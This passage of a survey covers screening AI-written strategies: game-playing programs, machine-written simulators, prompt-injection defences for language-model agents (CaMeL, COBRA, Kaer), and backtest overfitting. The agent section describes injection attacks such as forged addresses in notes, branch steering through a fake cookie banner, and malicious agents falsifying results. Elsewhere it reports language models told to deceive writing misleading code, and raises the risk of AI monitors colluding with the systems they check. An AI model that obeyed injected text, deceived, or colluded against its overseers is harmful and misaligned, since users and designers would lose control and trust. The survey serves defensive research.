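One of FAMOU's programs tries all 23 headings, simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each, and picks the best. Li and colleagues say the starting programs contained nothing like this, which is true of the 217-line program they print. But they also describe one of the four handwritten programs as using beam search, a method that explores several promising routes at once, to get home with the flag. The language model may therefore have extended an idea already in its material.

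*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports a clearer example from a game about collecting coins on a grid. A language model wrote a program that lists its possible moves, simulates the opponent's reply to each, and chooses the move that leads to the best score. The simulated opponent always takes the most points immediately available.

Such a program is still a fixed strategy in the same sense as DeepStack, as long as its calculation doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Test games remain valid because they run the search too. Reading the code becomes less useful because it shows how the program will compare moves but not which move it will choose. A reader can still find the assumption about the opponent, which is an obvious place for an attacker to start.

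Looking 1.5 seconds ahead to steer a vehicle is very different from resisting correction or deceiving a user. The concern is that FAMOU scores programs only on results, so if longer searches win more games, it will favour programs that plan further ahead. Designers who want to rule this out need a separate check, such as a strict limit on computing time per move, and would probably have to accept weaker play.

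### Programs that opponents can read

Designers can also screen a strategy by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can do this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

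The models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced all the names in the code. This accuracy is impressive for reading alone, but even the higher figure means about one mistake in eight on a question that a ten-round simulation would usually settle. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

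Opponents may also be able to read the code. In the van negotiation, being readable helps a firm seller and hurts a soft one. In a zero-sum game, a player gains nothing by letting an opponent read its strategy, and only a strategy with very low exploitability, such as Cepheus, is safe to publish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, programs that can read each other's code can make cooperation stable even in a single round. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both get 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

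Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied what language models do with this kind of access. Two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new one. They did this ten times. The programs could also read each other's current code during play. Some copies had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

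The models responded to the code they read. A second language model judged the programs and found a link to the opponent's previous program in more than 90% of the later ones. Models instructed to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the main users of misleading code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. The programs themselves read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the language models adapted the strategies by rewriting the programs between rounds.

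Pure score-maximizers took over the population in simulations of the coin game. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. These results come from one language model and two simple games.

Yang and colleagues tried something similar in Core War by giving three models the opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%, although it opened the opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell slightly. Reading the code therefore brought no clear advantage. This should reassure a defender little, because anyone with the code can also run it and train an attacker against it.

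Opponents often know something about a program without having all of its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) modelled this case and found that the more information programs had about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. Such cooperation helps two traders, but it is a problem for a designer who has one AI system check another, since the two may cooperate against the designer.

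## Machine-written simulators: a test that passes and a rule that is missing

Even an exact check is reliable only if the simulator's rules are correct. People can write a reliable poker simulator by hand because they know the rules well. Someone screening strategies for an unfamiliar game may have no simulator, but can now ask a language model to write one.

Researchers call a machine-written simulator a code world model. They usually accept it once it correctly predicts the moves in a set of random games. A simulator can pass this test perfectly and still lack a rule that decides many games between good players.

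### From a rulebook to a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves in a position, works out the position after each move, and gives the score. The researchers turned the recorded moves into automatic tests. When a test failed, the model received the error message and revised the program. It was allowed about 500 attempts.

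Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method, then chose moves by playing out many continuations in the simulator and concentrating on the moves that had led to good results. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function that infers what a player cannot see.

The team tested ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not already know them. In nine of the ten, the planner beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Some of these wins show little about planning, since Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 in a small chess variant. But in Connect Four it forfeited only three games and still lost all 200.

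Matches against the same planner using the true rules are a better test of the simulators. The table shows results for the five games without hidden information, averaged over going first and second.

| Game | Accuracy on new test moves | Wins against true rules | Losses against true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 6-by-6 board | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
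| Connect Four | 100% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Small chess variant | 100% | 33.5% | 30% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly wins in any of these games, but their figures for backgammon contradict this. A rule error in the remaining 0.07% of moves could explain the losses, as could something unrelated to the rules, such as a difference in how the two programs handled dice. The researchers do not investigate the cause.

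The method failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 attempts the programs passed only 78% of their tests, which was at least a clear warning in this case. The planner forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent with the true rules.

Lehrach and colleagues also used the simulators to produce fixed strategies. They trained five neural networks for each seat and kept the one that won most often against an opponent that moved at random. In Connect Four, the network chosen for the second seat won 99% of its games against a random player and 2% against Gemini. The simulator was accurate, but the opponent used for selection was too weak.

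### A rule that decides few random games

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested what happens when the simulator is wrong. The experiment used the small chess variant, in which each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5-by-5 board and wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the side with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game is a draw.

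The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. Random players often lose their generals early, while competent players protect them. In the original game, 43% of games between planners reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% of random games. In a smaller experiment, the figures were 28% and 7%.

A planner whose simulator lacks the rule scores being a piece behind at move 100 as a draw, so it doesn't avoid that outcome. An opponent who knows the rule can win a piece, guard the general and wait. The opponent doesn't have to know that the simulator is faulty, because playing to win under the true rules is enough to reach positions that random tests rarely cover.

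The next table shows how planners with different simulators scored against a planner with the true rules. Draws count as half a win.

| Simulator | Score | Score with the true rules on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, rule missing | 40.4% | 49.5% |
| Written by a language model, rule missing, test passed | 34.5% | 49.9% |
| Written by a language model from the full rules | 47.1% | 49.5% |

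The first row isolates the effect of the missing rule, because the simulator is otherwise correct. The difference is 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7), based on 2,400 games for that row and another 2,400 for the comparison.

For the second row, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 simulators from a description that left out the added rule. Each had to reproduce its own sample of 40 random games without error. Ten of the samples included a game decided by the missing rule, and all ten of those simulators failed. Of the other ten, nine passed and one failed for another reason. The nine that passed did worse than the hand-written version, probably because they had other small faults.

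A simulator without the rule was still correct for more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. In a 100-move game, a simulator missing the rule gets the final result wrong and almost nothing else, so an average over positions gives that error very little weight.

Neural networks that learn to predict their surroundings have a similar problem, which researchers call objective mismatch. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with showing in 2020 that better prediction can come with worse control. In a small comparison of three learned models, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that the one with the lowest prediction error was the worst for planning.

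### The expected cost of a missed rule

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm. Let r be the rule's rarity, the probability that it decides a random game and so exposes a simulator that lacks it. One random game misses the rule with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, the probabilities multiply, and N games all miss it with probability (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. Let κ be the play cost, the drop in the planner's average score when the rule is missing. If the test catches the omission, this cost is avoided, so the expected harm is

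$$\text{danger}(N)=\kappa\,(1-r)^{N}$$

For the added chess rule, r is about 0.025 and κ is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091.

| Random test games | Chance that all miss the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The danger is an average over many repetitions of the whole test. With 100 games, about 8% of repetitions miss the rule, and in those the planner loses the full 9.1 points. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a simulator's flaw is small. More testing makes a missing rule less likely, but the planner still loses just as many points if one is missing.

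The formula also shows why this test is safe for many games. Aguilar Martín tried adding several rules to Connect Four, and every one that strongly affected play decided at least 12% of random games. A test of 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time. But if a rule decides only one random game in 1,000, it takes about 4,600 games to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

How much the flaw hurts play depends on the opponent. Aguilar Martín measured this against a planner that knew the true rules but did not know about the flaw. A trained attacker might win more.

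### When more tests add less than they seem to

N is the number of independent random games, which can be far smaller than the number of checks. Forty random games of the chess variant contain about 1,300 moves, but only the last move of each game can reveal the added rule. Running a revised simulator on the same 40 games again does not increase N.

Testing each revision on new games creates a different problem if testing stops at the first pass. With 120 new games per round, a simulator without the rule has a 4.6% chance of passing any one round and about a 28% chance of passing at least once in seven rounds. In one experiment, six of 20 simulators passed this way without the rule. A final test on new games after all revisions avoids this problem, as long as a failure doesn't lead to another try.

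The formula also assumes that a rule will be added to the simulator once the test reveals it. In Aguilar Martín's experiments this usually didn't happen. With 200 games in the first round and new games after each revision, GPT-5.4 and its mini version each wrote 20 simulators, and none of the 40 included the rule. The error messages had cut off the correct results, so Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and tried 12 more times. All 12 simulators still lacked the rule, although nine were otherwise almost perfect. When the written description included the rule, the mini model programmed it correctly on the first attempt.

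Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translated rules instead of inferring them. The best systems can probably infer rules now. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Claude Opus 5 that completed every level of all 25 public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The games come without instructions, so the system had to work out the rules itself. Unlike the models in Aguilar Martín's study, it could choose its own experiments.

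### Beacon: 8,156 correct checks and no wins

Aguilar Martín designed a second game, Beacon, to show how badly random testing can fail when players have hidden information. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns until each has moved eight times. On every turn a player chooses between two actions, one safe and one that loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's own type and the number of turns taken so far. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who guesses right wins if the other guesses wrong. Guessing is easy for a competent player, because the opponent's safe moves reveal the type.

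The faulty simulator is correct except in the final round, where it infers the opposite type. Two random players both survive to that round with probability (1/2)<sup>16</sup>, or one in 65,536. In 2,000 random games, the simulator made no mistakes in 8,156 checks of its inferences. A planner using it lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct simulator. When both planners had the correct simulator, all 1,200 games were draws.

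Here the play cost is exactly 0.5, and 2,000 random games miss the flaw 97% of the time, so the danger is 0.485.

If a simulator was finished before the test began and passes N new random games, then with 95% confidence its errors affect at most about 3/N of random games, or 0.15% for 2,000 games. Beacon satisfies this bound because the flaw affects only 0.0015% of random games, but the flaw affects every game between competent players.

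Tests of how the board changes cannot detect this kind of error because they contain no information about what each player can see. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players, GPT-5.4 wrote a simulator from a description that omitted the hiding rule. The simulator passed every test of moves and results, but it showed players the correct view of the board in only 2% of cases.

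These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Aguilar Martín, the sole author, used small games and chose the chess rule because it was rare in random play and important in competent play. Beacon is an artificial game with a hand-built error. The chess result is stronger evidence about what happens in practice because simulators written by a language model reproduced it.

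### Testing along competent play

Aguilar Martín exposed the error in Beacon by replacing one of the test's 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner that used the true rules. This reference player always reaches the final round, and the revised test found four errors in 8,190 checks.

One game would not always be enough. If the added chess rule decided a quarter of the reference player's games, ten of those games would have about a 94% chance of revealing that the rule was missing. Random testing would need about 114 games for the same chance.

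The reference player has to use the real game or a simulator that the tester already trusts. If that simulator is complete and fast, the tester could screen strategies in it directly and would not need the machine-written one. The method is therefore most useful when real games are available but take a lot of time or other resources, or when records of expert play exist. To check inferences about hidden information, the tester must also learn afterwards what was hidden.

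The reference player must also reach the situations that matter in real use. A planner that relies on the faulty simulator is a poor choice, because it may avoid the positions where the simulator is wrong. A strong reference player can miss important positions too. Records of professional Go games, for example, are unlikely to include the cyclic attack. Tests based on competent play cover only the kind of play the tester chose, and an unusual opponent may reach positions the tests missed.

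Lehrach and colleagues used a similar method, but only to measure accuracy afterwards. Their new test moves came from 100 games in which each player either moved at random or used a planner with the true rules. The simulators had already passed their tests on five random games.

A tester can also search for errors without a reference player. In Beacon, a program found the error after examining 17 positions, exploring the deepest ones first. The search was easy because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In most games, the number of paths grows exponentially.

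In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) combine 100 random games with about five scenarios per game that a language model writes from a description of the rules. The scenarios cover cases such as a turn limit, which random play may seldom reach. They can catch a rule that is in the description but missing from the program, but a rule missing from the description will probably be missing from the scenarios too.

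The word "verified" can also mean a much weaker check. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a simulator if it runs and respects conditions its designer has stated, such as a quantity never going below zero. When a small language model wrote the simulators, all of them passed this check, although none followed the rules exactly.

### Correcting the simulator during play

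A simulator can also change as evidence comes in. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a simulator while playing and uses it to plan several moves ahead. After each move, a separate program compares the real screen with the predicted one. If they differ, the program abandons the rest of the plan and the agent revises the simulator. With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games.

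Pan and colleagues go further and prove statements about the rules their system has learned. In one experiment, the system had to prove that a level could not be solved within a given number of actions. It produced a valid, computer-checked proof in all six runs, but in two of them the learned rules were wrong, so the minimum number of actions it proved was wrong for the real game. After learning only that a shorter solution existed, the system corrected its rules and proved the right minimum in both cases.

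Such a proof carries over to the real game if the simulator correctly reproduces every optimal winning sequence, even if it is wrong elsewhere. This condition resembles Aguilar Martín's advice to test along competent play, but it is hard to confirm without already knowing the optimal sequences.

The ARC-AGI-3 games have no opponent, so a wrong prediction often leads to only a few extra moves. Correcting errors during play helps less in an adversarial game. In the chess variant, the simulator may appear to match the real game until move 100, when the real game announces that the opponent has won.

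## Language-model agents that fix their program before reading untrusted text

An AI agent that reads email or web pages for a user may find instructions written by an attacker. If the agent follows them, the attack, called a prompt injection, has succeeded.

The adversary's moves here are texts that the agent will later read, such as a calendar entry or a product review. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything it has opened so far, so any document may influence what it does next. One defence is to choose all the actions before the agent opens any documents. The result is a program, as in the capture-the-flag competition, but designers screen it by what it is allowed to do rather than by how often it wins.

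### Fixing the actions in advance

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe several such designs. In the simplest, plan-then-execute, a language model turns the user's request into a fixed list of actions. If a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, the list has two actions: read today's calendar, then email the boss. A calendar entry that tells the assistant to write to someone else cannot redirect the email, because the plan already contains the boss's address. The entry can still change what the email says, because the assistant writes it after reading the calendar.

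Limiting which tools the agent uses is not enough if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program, which can also specify where each result goes. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) uses this design and tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planner, which is a language model, writes the program from the user's request alone. A second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and applies security rules each time the program uses a tool.

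The design relies on the user's request being safe. An attacker who tricks a user into entering a malicious request can influence the planner directly, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

### Following one request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the budget to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The planner might write this program, adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

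```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(address, budget)
```

1. The interpreter opens the notes and labels them untrusted, because other people can edit them. The planner never receives the text.
2. The reader looks for Bob's address in the notes. It has to return an email address and nothing else. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from untrusted text.
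3. The interpreter opens the budget and records who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks its rule for that tool. Suppose the rule allows the email if the user supplied the address or if the recipient may already read the budget.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to delete the budget. The instruction may confuse the reader, but the reader can only return an address, and the program has no step that deletes anything.

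The attacker could instead replace Bob's address in the notes with their own, which requires no instruction. The program runs as the planner wrote it until the last line, where the rule blocks the email because the address came from the notes and the attacker is not allowed to read the budget. Without the rule, the attacker would receive the budget even though the sequence of actions never changed.

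The rule also blocks the email if the address really is Bob's but Bob is not yet on the list of people who may read the budget. The interpreter can't distinguish a genuine address from a forged one when both come from the same notes, so it has to prompt the user or abort.

The rule does not block every change to the data. If the user had asked the agent to send Bob a summary of notes that Bob was allowed to read, the attacker could still have made the summary false.

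### Why permission is easier to check than success

To screen a poker or Go strategy, a tester has to estimate how well it would do against the best possible opponent, which may be very hard to find. Screening the email rule doesn't require such an estimate, because the interpreter checks the origin of the address in the same way whatever the attacker writes in the notes. The rule therefore works even against attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as the labels and the interpreter are correct.

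*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of such a guarantee. If a system permanently removes the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, that is enough to stop injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, however the model responds to them. The guarantee does not cover a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret.

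Designers of these agents also have a safe default, since a program that stops without acting breaks none of these rules. The designer of an email agent can therefore reject every doubtful plan and lose only the work those plans would have done. A poker player has no safe default, because folding every hand loses money. However, rules about permitted actions do not make an agent good at its task.

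Designers can check some rules before the program runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every path the planner's program could take and checks each one. In the budget example, it would find that an untrusted address reaches the email tool. It would then describe the problem to the planner, which could try again. No tool has run yet, so the description contains no text from the attacker.

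CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 rules from CaMeL's original evaluation this way. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a file at that moment. CaMeLoT can also check the order of actions, for example that an agent gets approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote to test this, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

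### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test set, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 629 attack cases and 97 tasks involving banking, workplace messages, travel and office work. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, describe the success rate of attacks on it as near zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably help with these. In another 17, both systems rejected the plan for breaking a security rule.

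In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured more directly how much such rules reduce task completion. Their system writes a complete plan, including branches and loops, and checks it before using any tool. The planner gets only one attempt, so it cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until one passes. Without the security check, the system completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks when there were no attacks. With the check, it completed 29.0%, and no attacks succeeded.

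Most of this loss occurred because legitimate tasks often use outside information. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file. A plan written in advance can include reading the file and sending money, but the amount and account number are in the file. A rule that accepts only trusted payment details blocks legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

Branches cause a similar problem. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), a user asks an agent to check the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The planner can write this condition in advance, but the rating comes from the shop. Girrens and Wang's check treats every action in a branch as untrusted if untrusted data determines whether that branch runs, so it rejects the plan if purchases require trusted data.

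Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that these defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It requires the defended agent to work without help, while the undefended agent can take actions that would need a person's approval in a real product.

They therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete without approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. FIDES, which is similar to CaMeL but plans one step at a time, completed 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%, partly because its planner has access to the security rules and can look for a plan that satisfies them.

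Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks an instruction hidden in the email would let the attack through.

### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

Paying a bill takes the same steps whatever the bill contains. In other tasks, the agent can't know what to do next until it has read something. A checkout page may require it to log in first, for example, and the login may need a code sent by email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of repairing software, where each fix changes which test fails next.

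According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of planning. They wrote 60 new tasks that all need it and tested several defences on them. These are the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter: choose the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
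| Progent: update tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT: start with a plan and check departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks, so its security means little here. DRIFT stopped almost all the attacks but completed only a little over half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The attacks were fairly simple, so a determined attacker might do better against DRIFT.

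Another approach is to train the model to ignore injected instructions and let it plan freely. A model trained this way in *SecPO* completed 43 of the 60 tasks when there were no attacks, the same as the undefended model and a much higher rate than any defence in the table achieved. However, training gives no guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers bypassed more than a dozen defences that lacked guarantees, including some based on training.

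### Plans with many branches

A planner can handle some uncertainty by writing instructions for several possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. At each branch, a second model looks at the screen, and the interpreter uses that model's answer to choose the path.

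These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that did not run in a given attempt.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. They base their claim that the defence keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on the second figure. In practice, a user would need to be able to tell which attempt had worked and undo the others.

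The extra branches also give attackers more opportunities. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already contains a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's website. The attacker has only triggered an action that the planner wrote for another purpose. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such tricks by checking the page's code and using another model as a second check, but these defenses missed some attacks.

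*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to each branch. Before the agent sees any web page, the paper's system, COBRA, sets which sites each branch may contact and, where possible, which operations and values it may use. A branch for closing a cookie banner would then not be allowed to open an unrelated site.

In the COBRA team's branch-steering tests, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with a fixed branching plan, and never against COBRA. Without attacks, COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the fixed-plan agent. The team designed these tests around COBRA's protections, so results on other test sets are more informative. On one of those sets, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA was given only a list of permitted sites, because the attacks used other functions of a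 permitted site. COBRA stopped all 19 when it was given a detailed list of each site's functions, but many sites do not publish such a list.

COBRA also cannot distinguish messages by their meaning. If the user has asked the agent to post a comment, COBRA treats a harmless comment and an offensive one as the same permitted operation.

Agents that plan without seeing the screen still complete fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%. Both had up to five attempts per task.

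To reduce this loss, Zingrillo and colleagues generated five plans and merged them into one that kept their different alternatives. Of 55 tasks that had previously taken two to five attempts, the merged plan completed 27 on the first. A filter that keeps only one candidate, as filters normally do, may discard the branch that the agent turns out to need.

### Revising the plan without passing on the attacker's words

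In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan covering every possible course of events becomes either too complicated to analyse or too permissive to be safe. Their system starts with a short plan and changes it only when a step fails. It coordinates several agents, such as one that searches files and one that writes code, and assumes any of them may be malicious.

When an agent can't complete a step, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, which includes missing files and denied access. The planner receives this reason but none of the agent's own words. The planner can then repeat the step, give it to another agent, add a new step or make one of a few other changes. Before it runs, the new plan must follow the same rules as the original about which tools each agent may use and who may receive its results. Safe re-solving in poker similarly allows new moves as long as they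 preserve a guarantee from the original strategy.

A malicious agent can still lie about why a step failed, which may lead the planner to make an unnecessary change. But the agent can't tell the planner to run a particular script, as it could if the planner read its explanation.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require a change of plan and 14 attacker goals. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for an undefended system and 69.8% for an earlier defence called ControlValve. When all the agents were honest, Kaer completed 64.3% of the tasks and ControlValve completed 54.3%.

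In most of the remaining attacks, an agent reported false results for steps it claimed to have completed. Kaer passes these results to later steps without checking whether they are true. In a separate comparison, adding a language model to check them raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%. That model has to read what the malicious agent wrote, so an attacker could try to deceive it as well.

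## Trading rules: choosing the best of many backtests

An email agent can satisfy a security rule by doing nothing, but a trading firm can't earn money that way. It has to screen its algorithms for performance, and each improvement can bring in more money. A trading algorithm is a complete contingent strategy because it specifies what to buy or sell after any history of prices. Firms generate thousands or even millions of these algorithms, test them on past prices, and trade with the best. With so many candidates, the winner may have been lucky, and a test on past prices can't show how the market would react to its trades.

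### How a backtest works

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed in the past. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a popular rule, which is to own a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is higher than its average over the last n days, where m is smaller than n. A researcher picks values for m and n and applies the rule to each day in the price record, using only the prices known by then. A program adds up the profits and losses, subtracts trading costs, and repeats the test with the next pair of values. With thresholds for buying and selling, a limit on losses, and thousands of securities to test, there are billions of combinations.

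Researchers usually rank the results by the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

$$SR=\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe asset such as a government note, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A rule that earns an average of 0.05% a day above the safe return, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

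### The best of 1,000 worthless rules

Suppose a rule is worthless, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over y years of data, its measured ratio will be roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. With five years of data, the standard deviation is 0.45, so the rule has about a 1.3% chance of scoring 1 or more. If a firm tests 1,000 such rules independently, about 13 will score that high.

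The firm will pick the highest score. For N independent worthless rules, Bailey and colleagues give its expected value as approximately

$$E[\max]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where Z<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is about 0.577.

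The formula uses the fact that the largest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The distribution's peak is near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, which is 3.09 standard deviations for 1,000 rules. Its width is roughly the distance from that level to the one a draw exceeds with probability 1/(Ne). The second level is 3.38, so the width is about 0.29. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577 widths above its peak, so the expected maximum is 3.09 + 0.577 × 0.29, or about 3.26 standard deviations. Dividing by √5 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.46, which looks excellent even though the expected ratio of the firm's best rule in future trading is zero.

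The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Worthless rules tested | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

Most of the inflation in the best backtest result comes from the first few dozen trials. With five years of data, testing 45 independent rules is enough to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance. More data helps, but new market data accumulates only as time passes.

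Real candidates often resemble one another, which weakens the effect. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss limit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts about 1.9 for the best of 8,800 independent rules, and 1.27 for the best of about 100. Yet a standard significance test, which assumes the researcher tried only one rule, gave less than a 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

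### Correcting for the number of trials

The usual safeguard is to hold back part of the price record for a final test. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argue that this is unreliable in finance. Researchers already know roughly how markets moved in the held-back years, and if one strategy fails the final test, they can try another.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead raise the standard according to how many strategies the researcher tried. They compare the observed ratio with the expected best of N worthless rules, SR<sub>0</sub>, instead of with zero:

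$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period instead of per year. The denominator adjusts for non-normal returns using their skewness, s (negative when large losses are more common than large gains), and their kurtosis, k (high when extreme returns are common).

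Suppose the best of 1,000 rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years of daily, normally distributed returns. SR<sub>0</sub> is then 1.46 in annual terms, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.89. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.95 would require an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. If the count of 1,000 is right, the test is strict, because the best of 1,000 independent worthless rules would reach a ratio of 2 only about 0.4% of the time. The larger problem is that researchers rarely report how many rules they tried.

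The second correction estimates how often the selection procedure itself fails:

1. Record every candidate's daily profits and losses over the same dates, and cut the record into 16 equal slices.
2. Choose eight slices and find the candidate that did best on them.
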